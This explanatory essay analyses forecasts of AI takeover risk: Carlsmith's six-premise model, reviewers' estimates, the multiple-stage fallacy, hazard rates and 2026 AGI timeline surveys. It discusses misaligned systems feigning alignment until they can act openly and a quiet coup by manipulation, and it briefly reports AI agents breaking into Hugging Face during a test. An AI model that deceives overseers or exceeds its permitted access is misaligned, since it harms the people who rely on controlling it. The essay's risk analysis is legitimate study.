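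The alignment difficulty step compares how hard it is to build a safe system with how hard it is to build an unsafe one that still looks attractive to deploy. A system is "safe" here if it would not seek power in misaligned ways in any situation it would actually meet once deployed. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that stayed safe in every possible situation, because developers select systems for good behaviour on some measure and don't directly control their objectives. Safety in the situations that actually arise might be much easier, since developers can limit a system's abilities and watch what it does. An unsafe system might look attractive by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. Developers might also deploy a system they have doubts about because it is profitable or because a competitor is about to release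 one.

A trillion dollars of damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and far below one estimate of $16 trillion for what Covid-19 cost the United States. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that power-seeking would cause less damage than this, mainly because he expected people to get a warning from smaller failures first. He put the chance of disempowerment at only 40% even after a trillion dollars of damage, because he expected failures that large to set off recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. This response might fail if AI abilities grew very fast, safer systems were less competitive, or misaligned systems behaved well until they could act openly. He considered it very likely that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, though he had thought about this step least.

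The product of the six figures is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. The chance of takeover is the 5.4% in the row above, because takeover doesn't depend on whether the result is bad. In most of the remaining 95%, nobody is tempted to deploy a dangerous system. In 35 of every 100 cases, APS systems aren't feasible by 2070. In 13 more, nobody has a strong incentive to build them, and in another 31, safe systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would be tempted to deploy. In only 15 are people tempted to deploy dangerous systems but still avoid disempowerment. With a 2030 deadline, the timelines premise would need a much lower figure, and the others might change too.

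### How small changes compound

Suppose a reader finds Carlsmith's reasoning persuasive but would put each of the first five figures ten points higher, and catastrophe at 98%. The result is

75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 98% = 12.4%.

Someone who lowers the same figures by the same amounts gets

55% × 70% × 30% × 55% × 30% × 92% = 1.8%.

These readers' final estimates differ by a factor of seven, although they would agree on whether most of the premises are more likely true than false. A ten-point change in one premise's probability also changes the product more when the original probability is low. Raising 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

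Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall probability to more than 10%. He didn't say in his note which premises changed, but by the arithmetic above, none had to change much.

### Other people's answers

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and fill in their own figures. Twelve of them allowed it to publish their answers, two anonymously. It also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the same premises to superforecasters, under a contract that Open Philanthropy lists at $231,000. The superforecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published their medians in *Superforecasting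 the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | Over 77% |
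| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
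| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest, and two premises account for most of the gap. Thorstad, a philosopher, put the probability of alignment difficulty at one in a thousand and that of disempowerment at one in two hundred, partly because he doubted that AI systems would have a general reason to seek power. The anonymous computer scientist also thought disempowerment extremely unlikely, but may have misread the catastrophe premise.

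Without those two reviewers, the range runs from 0.4% to 77%, and the same premises still matter a great deal. Multiplying Kokotajlo's six figures gives 44%, about 108 times Garfinkel's result. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5 to that gap, disempowerment a factor of 3.2 and timelines a factor of 2.6. The other three premises contribute a combined factor of only 2.6.

Wallace and the software engineer both estimated 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but dangerous if built, while the engineer expected them by then and trusted people to prevent serious failures. If both learned that APS systems were feasible and kept their other estimates the same, Wallace's overall estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

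The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to his 14%. Carlsmith thought such damage would lead to disempowerment in 40% of cases, whereas the superforecasters thought 5%. Their estimate for disempowerment is therefore 0.5%, a tenth of his. They also doubted that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters.

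He didn't move far towards their overall estimate of 1%. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much their track records on shorter-term questions mattered for one with a 2070 deadline, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he conceded that their answers made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

Multiplying a group's median estimates for each premise can give a different result from taking the median of its members' overall estimates. For the superforecasters, the product of the medians for all six premises is 0.2%, but the median overall estimate is 1%. For the twelve reviewers, the product is about 9% and the median overall estimate is about 3%. These differences can arise without a calculation error because the median for each premise may come from a different person, so the product can reflect a set of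 beliefs that nobody in the group holds.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The most common objection to Carlsmith's method is that breaking an event into many steps makes it look too unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each a probability of 50%, which multiply to 1.6%. After Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chances at 74%.

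Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People fail to assume fully that the earlier stages have happened, they hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip a stage.

An invented example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose two safeguards stand between a misaligned AI and a takeover, and both depend on a government that is either competent or incompetent. The two possibilities are equally likely. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time under a competent government and 90% of the time under an incompetent one, so before anything happens each has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%. But if the first safeguard fails, the government is probably incompetent, and the chance that the second fails rises to

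90% × 90% + 10% × 10% = 82%.

The correct answer is therefore 50% × 82% = 41%. Carlsmith's last few premises have roughly this structure. A world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage probably has weak regulation and poor safety methods, and a forecaster has to imagine that world before judging whether people would recover.

People who have learned to beware of overconfidence make the second error more easily. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* splits a market price of about 75% for Trump into roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Without the market price, 90% might have sounded reckless. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that anyone can add steps such as "the universe hasn't collapsed yet". Ten such steps would lower the total by about a tenth if the forecaster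 were too modest to go above 99% on any of them.

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers suspected that this had happened to them. Garfinkel was surprised when his answers multiplied to 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have lowered the result even if takeover does require them all, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. Kokotajlo gave 65% overall although his premises implied 44%, partly to correct for the fallacy. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its survey whether multiplying gave them a different answer from estimating the outcome directly.

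These doubts don't show that forecasters should stop dividing the question into steps. A takeover may depend on many conditions whether or not anyone lists them. Carlsmith replied in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that a single overall guess can hide how many conditions there are. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start. His mistake was to expect a candidate who had won four stages to still have only even odds at each remaining one.

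Carlsmith tested his estimate with a shorter version of the argument. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building tempting but unsafe systems, and 20% to those systems then causing an existential catastrophe by disempowering people. The product is again about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

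The third error, leaving out routes, affects the 5%, which Carlsmith calls a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or a system below the APS threshold might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

The trillion-dollar premise is a larger problem for forecasting takeover, because an AI could take over without causing that much damage. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 study, turned Carlsmith's argument into a computer model. Participants at a workshop on the study described AI systems that people trust and that acquire resources legally, as well as a quiet coup by manipulation and economic pressure. Either could end in takeover, but in Carlsmith's chain it would count as safe if the damage stayed below a trillion dollars.

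### Is survival the default?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long warned of AI takeover, objects that Carlsmith treats safety as the default, since in his chain humanity escapes if any one premise is false. Soares thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Someone has to build an aligned AGI and use it to remove the danger before any other developer makes a fatal mistake. He expects governments to respond badly even to clear warnings, and he doubts there will be many, because he thinks few AIs will be able to do great damage without also being able to take over.

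People who tend to assign uncertain steps a probability of, say, 80% can reach very different estimates depending on which outcome they treat as the default. If a takeover needs six conditions at 80% each, its probability is 26%. If survival needs six such conditions, the probability of takeover or some other disaster is 74%. Lifland, a forecaster, suspected this kind of bias in Carlsmith's report. He suggested asking how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because avoiding one disaster may still leave the danger in place.

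Rob Bensinger put a similar worry more simply in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means a 95% chance of no such catastrophe, which struck him as far too confident. The 95% seems less bold given that more than a third of it comes from Carlsmith's doubt that APS systems would be feasible in time. But someone who doesn't share that doubt needs other reasons to be so confident.

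The wording alone can't explain why Soares gives over 77% and Carlsmith about 5%. Soares used three steps that closely match Carlsmith's short version:

- Carlsmith: 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%
- Soares: 85% × 95% × 95% = 77%

Both list the same number of conditions for catastrophe. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on timelines, 2.7 on alignment difficulty, and 4.8 on the chance that dangerous systems then cause a catastrophe. The last difference comes mostly from disagreement about how well people would respond.

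*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a case against Soares's view. People have survived earlier dangers without a complete plan, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they avoided nuclear war. A model in which survival requires a specific list of successes leaves out that possibility. Forecasters may also treat the warning "this will happen unless people act" as the prediction "this will happen", even though the warning may cause people to act. Soares would answer that nuclear weapons had few owners and no goals of their own, while any of many AI developers could lose control of a system that works against its containment.

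Listing ways to fail has its own characteristic error, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If a forecaster thinks of ten routes to takeover and gives each a 5% chance, treating them as independent gives

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

The routes to a takeover may all depend on one thing, such as whether AI systems want power at all. If there is a 10% chance that they do, and every route fails if they don't, the total probability of a takeover can't exceed 10%, even if a forecaster lists so many routes that a takeover seems certain.

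### When each step is itself uncertain

Nobody knows whether the right figure for disempowerment is 40%, 20% or 70%. A pseudonymous essay therefore replaced each of Carlsmith's six figures with a range of possible values and concluded that the risk was lower than people had thought. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reproduces the effect by starting from Carlsmith's 5% and giving each premise an increasingly wide distribution around his figure. As the distributions widen, the median result falls to about 0.75% and keeps falling. This doesn't mean the risk is lower, because knowing less about the world doesn't make it safer.

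The two safeguards from the earlier example show what goes wrong. This time, suppose that separate agencies run them, so that one may be competent and the other not. Each safeguard's chance of failing is still either 10% or 90%. The chance that both fail is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with each case equally likely. The median is 9%, well below the 25% that comes from multiplying 50% by 50%. But the mean is

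(1% + 9% + 9% + 81%) / 4 = 25%.

The probability that an event happens is the mean, because the mean counts the rare but very dangerous case in proportion to its danger. The median has fallen only because most combinations contain at least one low number. If a forecaster lists conditions for survival instead, the same calculation raises the median risk, which is another sign that the effect comes from the set-up and isn't evidence about AI.

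A forecaster who wants the probability of takeover needs the mean, but the median and other percentiles matter for some other questions. For example, astronomers multiply several very uncertain quantities to estimate how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains. To judge how likely it is that there are none, they need to know how much of the distribution lies below one, and wider uncertainty can increase that share.

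The mean stays the same only if the uncertainties are independent. The general formula for two steps is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and cov, the covariance, measures whether the two values tend to be high or low together. When separate agencies run the safeguards, the covariance is zero. When one government runs both, it is 16 percentage points, which accounts for the difference between 25% and the correct 41%. So shared uncertainty about how competent people will be, or how hard alignment is, raises the chance of takeover above the simple product of the means. The 2023 model treats the premises as independent, although its description acknowledges that they probably aren't.

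The model also shows how far experts disagree. It fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise, then creates simulated experts by drawing an answer from each distribution. Half of the simulated experts put the probability of existential catastrophe below 1%, while one in ten puts it above 15%. Because the model draws each answer separately, it can combine Wallace's timelines with Soares's pessimism about alignment, so a simulated expert may hold a set of beliefs that no real reviewer would accept.

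### The premises in 2026

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that evidence could support or undermine, such as the claim that some capable AI systems will develop misaligned goals. The AI systems of 2026 bear on some of the premises more than others:

- Timelines is much harder to doubt than in 2021, because AI agents can already plan and carry out software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and 2070 is still 44 years away.
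- Incentives is also harder to doubt, since the leading AI companies compete to sell such agents.
- Alignment difficulty is somewhat harder to doubt after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, although faults that developers find in tests can also make them less willing to release a system.
- High-impact failures is a little harder to doubt for the same reason, but no incident has come anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage.
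- Disempowerment is perhaps slightly easier to doubt, because OpenAI responded to its agents' behaviour by pausing some training, the kind of correction Carlsmith hoped for, though more capable systems could be much harder to stop.
- Catastrophe is about as easy to doubt as before, because it depends on how good a future under AI control would be.

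## The chance before a given date

Carlsmith gave all his premises one distant deadline, 2070, so the speed of each step made little difference to his answer. With a deadline at the start of 2030, speed matters a great deal. An AGI that appears in December 2029 would have only one month to take over, however dangerous it is. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when AGI will arrive, how likely it is to ever take over, and how long the takeover would take.

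### Adding up the years

For each year before the deadline, the forecaster multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in that year by the chance that it ever leads to a takeover, then by the chance that the takeover is complete in time. Adding the results for all the years gives the forecast:

P(takeover by *T*) = Σ *a*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) × *F*(*T* − *t*).

Here *T* is the deadline, and the sum runs over every year *t* before it. The chance that AGI arrives in year *t* is *a*(*t*), and *q*(*t*) is the chance that an AGI arriving then ever leads to a takeover. *F*(*d*) is the share of those takeovers that are complete within *d* years of AGI's arrival.

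Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving at the start of each of the years 2027, 2028 and 2029, and that it leads to a takeover in 20% of cases. Half of those takeovers are complete within one year, 75% within two and 90% within three.

| AGI arrives at the start of | Chance of arrival | Chance of takeover | Complete by the end of 2029 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 20% | 90% | 1.8% |
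| 2028 | 10% | 20% | 75% | 1.5% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1.0% |

The chance of a takeover by the end of 2029 is the total, 4.3%. A forecaster who ignored the delay would get 30% × 20% = 6%. The extra 1.7 points come from takeovers that would happen after 2029.

Published estimates of how fast AI would improve after a first milestone vary a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project. One of their milestones is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, superintelligence follows a year later. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland said he found that changing one of these assumptions, the speed at which AI systems get better at choosing research directions, lengthens the gap to 1.75 years. In early 2025, forecasters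 on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and related questions expected 3.5 years between "weakly general" AI and superintelligence.

These gaps begin at different milestones, and a takeover need not coincide with superintelligence. But the length of the delay matters a lot when the deadline is close. If every takeover in the example took exactly one year, all three arrival dates would count, and the chance of a takeover before the deadline would be 6%. At 1.75 years, only the arrivals in 2027 and 2028 would count, and the chance would be 4%. At 42 months, even an AGI that arrived at the start of 2027 would not take over until mid-2030, after the deadline, so the chance would be zero.

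The chance of takeover could also depend on when AGI arrives, because researchers who have had more time to work on alignment may build safer systems. If the chance were 30% for an AGI that arrives in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, the eventual risk would still be 6%, but the risk before the deadline would rise from 4.3% to 4.7%.

As a shortcut, a forecaster who already has an overall probability can multiply it by the share of the risk that falls before the deadline. Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) asks when the catastrophe would happen. In early 2025, its 161 forecasters put a quarter of the probability before the end of July 2029, half before June 2036 and three quarters before late January 2051. With that timing, a 20% chance of such a catastrophe this century implies a 5% chance before the end of July 2029. The timing of a takeover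 could differ, since the Metaculus question is about mass death.

### When AGI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Most of the institute's panel must also agree that the system exists. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

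Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI sooner. In June 2026, they gave the "first general AI system" a 25% chance of being announced by March 2029, 50% by February 2033 and 75% by June 2041. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the site's definition as too strict, because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too loose, because a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The site also seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, almost twenty years after Metaculus's current 25% date.

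The AI Futures Project has the earliest dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The group uses "AGI" for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader of the update interpreted one of its charts as showing a roughly 50% chance of AGI by July 2029, and a reply accepted that interpretation.

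One of the group's methods is simple enough to reproduce. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was a factor of 2, and he thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of about 20. The method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially, and he put its doubling time at five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

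log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months,

so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. The starting point is hard to measure. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported a speed-up of about 4, while an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found between 1.04 and 1.2 and probably underestimated it. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date by a year. Halstead's version of the group's full model gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%, partly because the model might omit something important, as the AI Futures Project explains.

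In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is rough: METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The group also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

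The next table applies the sum to three of these forecasts. It uses the 20% chance of takeover and the delays from the worked example, the assumption that the slowest tenth of takeovers finish in the fourth year, and linear interpolation between the published dates.

| AGI dates from | AGI before 2030 | Takeover before 2030 | Takeover before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 5% | 0.7% | 7% |
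| Metaculus, June 2026 | 30% | 4% | 15–20% |
| AI Futures Project, reader's figure from April | Over 50% | 7% | Up to 20% |

The choice of AGI dates changes the forecast for 2030 by a factor of about ten, but the forecast for 2050 by a factor of less than three. Under the two earlier sets of dates, AGI will probably have arrived by 2050, so the forecast approaches its maximum of 20%, the chance of takeover if AGI arrives. Two people who disagree about the chance of takeover before 2030 may therefore agree about how dangerous AGI is and disagree only about when it will arrive.

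The experts' 5% for 2030 is the least well-supported number in the table, because the institute published no date earlier than 2039 and the 2030 figure comes from the straight line. The experts may also underestimate how fast AI is improving. They were asked how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is only one benchmark, and doing well on it is far from outperforming professionals in every office job.

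In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a figure for each term in the sum. He puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates the time from the arrival of such AI to a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under 3 years, 50% that it is under 10 and 75% that it is under 50. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity.

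Linear interpolation between Alexander's dates gives AI about a 6% chance of passing the point of no return before 2030 and a 40% chance before 2050. Multiplying by 20% gives a risk of about 1% before 2030 and 8% before 2050. Combining his AGI dates with the much shorter delays from the worked example would raise the risk before 2030 to 5%. Alexander calls his estimate of the delay "hand-wavey", but for an early deadline it matters as much as his estimate of whether AI will be hostile.

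### The risk in a single year

Forecasters can also express the risk as a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. If the hazard rates for successive years are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance that the event happens within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ).

In the worked example, the chance of takeover is 1% by the end of 2027, 2.5% by the end of 2028 and 4.3% by the end of 2029. The hazard rate is 1% in the first year, 1.5 / 99 = 1.5% in the second and 1.8 / 97.5 = 1.8% in the third. It rises even though AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year, because some takeovers that begin in one year finish in a later one.

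In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and published his own estimate of the chance that fast AI progress leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He gave 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would produce only

1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%

over three years, so he must expect the danger to grow. To reach 15%, the hazard rate *h* in the second and third years has to satisfy 0.96 × (1 − *h*)² = 0.85, which makes it about 5.9%.

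Christiano described his numbers as subjective and possibly unstable, so the decimal means little. If his 15% could mean anything from 13% to 17%, the later hazard rate would be between 4.8% and 7%, still above the first year's. The increase fits his reasons for concern. He thought AI systems might be able to fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. Six months of automated research might then produce more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years. The danger is greatest once research is automated, which is more likely to have happened by the second or third year than by the first.

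In 2023 he estimated a 22% chance of takeover, with no deadline. By 2026 he gave a 15% chance of takeover within the next three years alone. Part of the reason may be that he now expects AGI sooner, since he says his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress. A forecaster who starts to expect AGI several years sooner can multiply the probability of takeover before a near deadline without thinking AGI any more dangerous.

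### What people are assumed to do

Two months later, Christiano gave three public lectures, which he and Wiblin published together. He said there was a high risk of takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real chance was much lower because developers would not go as fast as possible, but he still considered it exceptionally high under realistic policies.

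The coin flip does not replace the 15%. It assumes a particular policy and has no stated deadline, while the September figure covers three years and all the policies he thought possible. An invented example shows how they could fit together. Suppose there is a one in five chance that developers race ahead, with a 50% chance of takeover within three years, and a four in five chance that they are more careful, with a 6% chance. The overall figure is

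20% × 50% + 80% × 6% = 14.8%.

A person who became certain that developers would race would raise this forecast from 15% to 50% without learning anything new about AI systems.

Christiano also said on a podcast, quoted by the blog thezvi, that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead. This may not be an increase over his earlier 4%, which is also closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. He did mention new evidence, including better AI performance in mathematics and the reported doubling of the pace at Anthropic.

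He gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development did not slow down. If losing control in that year requires superintelligence, a risk above 10% implies a more than 30% chance of losing control within the year if superintelligence arrives. Someone who accepts that conditional chance but gives superintelligence only a 3% chance of arriving in time would put the risk at around 1%.

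The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption. In August 2026, its forecasters decided to forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible. Until then, they had not settled whether they were allowing for government action to slow AI. Anyone who uses their dates to estimate the actual chance of takeover without adjusting for a possible slowdown will get too high a result.

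A pause in AI development matters more for a forecast with a deadline than for one without. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and he thinks it could delay the danger by 20 to 50 years. He still puts the overall risk at about 20%, mainly because delay would mostly leave the eventual risk unchanged, but it would lower the chance of a takeover before 2050. If a pause pushed the danger past 2050 in 40% of cases, the 8% calculated from his other figures would fall to about 5%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since he expects pauses mainly in worlds where AI advances slowly and less of the danger would come before 2050 anyway.

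### Quiet years

A forecast with a fixed deadline should usually fall as time passes without the event. At a constant hazard rate of 4% a year, the chance of a takeover is 1 − 0.96⁴ = 15.1% with four years left and 11.5% with three. The forecast falls because there is one less year in which a takeover could happen, not because the forecaster has become more optimistic about AI.

A forecaster who gives 15% with four years left and again with three has become more worried, because 15% over three years requires a higher hazard rate, 5.3% a year. But a decline is not always a concession. If Christiano's three-year forecast stood at 11.5% in September 2027, the decline would reflect only the passing of the first year.

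A forecast for "the next three years" behaves differently because its deadline moves forward as time passes. If Christiano's annual hazard rate stayed at 5.9% after the first year, his forecast for September 2029 would drop from 15% to 11.5%, while his new three-year forecast, running to September 2030, would be 16.7%. A newspaper could accurately report that his estimate had fallen or risen, depending on which deadline it used.

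Years without a takeover can also lower a forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 8% a year or zero, which makes the chance of a takeover in the first year 4%. A year without a takeover is slightly more probable if the rate is zero, so after one such year the chance of a takeover in the second year falls to 3.8%. The change is small because a year without a takeover was likely at either rate.

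Forecasts of AGI dates shift for the same reason. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave AGI a 25% chance by November 2027 and a 50% chance by July 2032. If they had spread the first 25 percentage points evenly over the months until November 2027, ten months without AGI would have ruled out about 9 of those points. Rescaling the remaining 91 or so to 100% moves the 25% date to March 2029, which matches the actual forecast in June 2026. The exact match is partly luck, since forecasters probably gave the nearest months less than an equal share.

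The same calculation would have moved the median to spring 2034, but the forecasters put it at February 2033. News about AI during those ten months probably kept the median from moving that far. The forecasters expected AGI sooner than the passage of time alone would suggest, though a reader who looked only at the dates might think they had become more sceptical about AI.

### The year in which the risk reaches 10%

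A forecaster can choose a probability and give the year by which it is reached, rather than the reverse. AGI forecasts that do this usually give the year for a 50% chance. Some campaigners for an AI pause want people to plan around the 10% date instead, because the stakes are so high. They argue that a 10% chance of aliens landing this year would cause an emergency response. Critics reply that the forecasts these campaigners rely on use tests, such as video games and multiple-choice questions, that a harmless system could pass.

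That objection is weaker if the 10% refers to takeover rather than AGI, but the chance of takeover can reach 10% much later than the chance of AGI does. If AGI leads to takeover in 20% of cases, the risk of takeover by a given date reaches 10% only when there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived early enough to lead to takeover by then. With the delays from the worked example, that happens around 2031 using the AI Futures Project's dates from April, in late 2034 using Metaculus's dates, and around 2060 using those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Doubling the chance that AGI leads to takeover to 40% brings the Metaculus date forward by four years, to late 2030. Under Christiano's figures from September 2026, the risk of takeover reaches 10% after about two years, in the autumn of 2028.

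A date is more useful than a probability to someone who has to finish something in time, such as a government that needs five years to set up an inspection system. Forecasting a date also avoids the debate over whether 2030 or 2050 is the right deadline. But someone who thinks AGI has less than a 10% chance of ever leading to takeover has no date to give, so an average of people's dates would leave out these sceptics.

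The date by which the risk reaches a given level also tends to move later as time passes. At a constant 4% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 10% after 2.6 years, and after a year without a takeover, that point is still 2.6 years away. Critics could fairly point out that the 10% date is always less than three years off, although each forecast is consistent with the one before. A forecaster can make that consistency easier to check by publishing probabilities for several fixed calendar years and updating them all together.

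## Asking experts and forecasters

Christiano's figures are one person's judgment, whereas surveys, panels and tournaments collect many people's. Very few ask about takeover, and most ask about mass death, extinction or permanent "disempowerment". The results depend on who replies, how the organisers word the question and how they combine the answers.

### Surveys published in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI in successive waves. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to human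 workers, the median expert gave the catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median answers rise to 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. A likely reason is that slow progress almost rules out very dangerous AI before 2030 but leaves another seventy years for it to arrive before 2100.

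The institute published no overall figure, so a forecaster has to weight the two futures. Someone who gave slow progress a 70% chance and rapid progress 30% would get

70% × 0.08% + 30% × 1% = 0.36%

by 2030. This ignores the panel's middle scenario, moderate progress. The weights are also hard to obtain. In 2025, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, and it reported that percentage as the scenario's probability. But an expert who is certain of moderate progress might still expect colleagues to disagree about it, and would then seem to give the other scenarios a chance. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum also complained that even the slow scenario in that wave came close to AGI.

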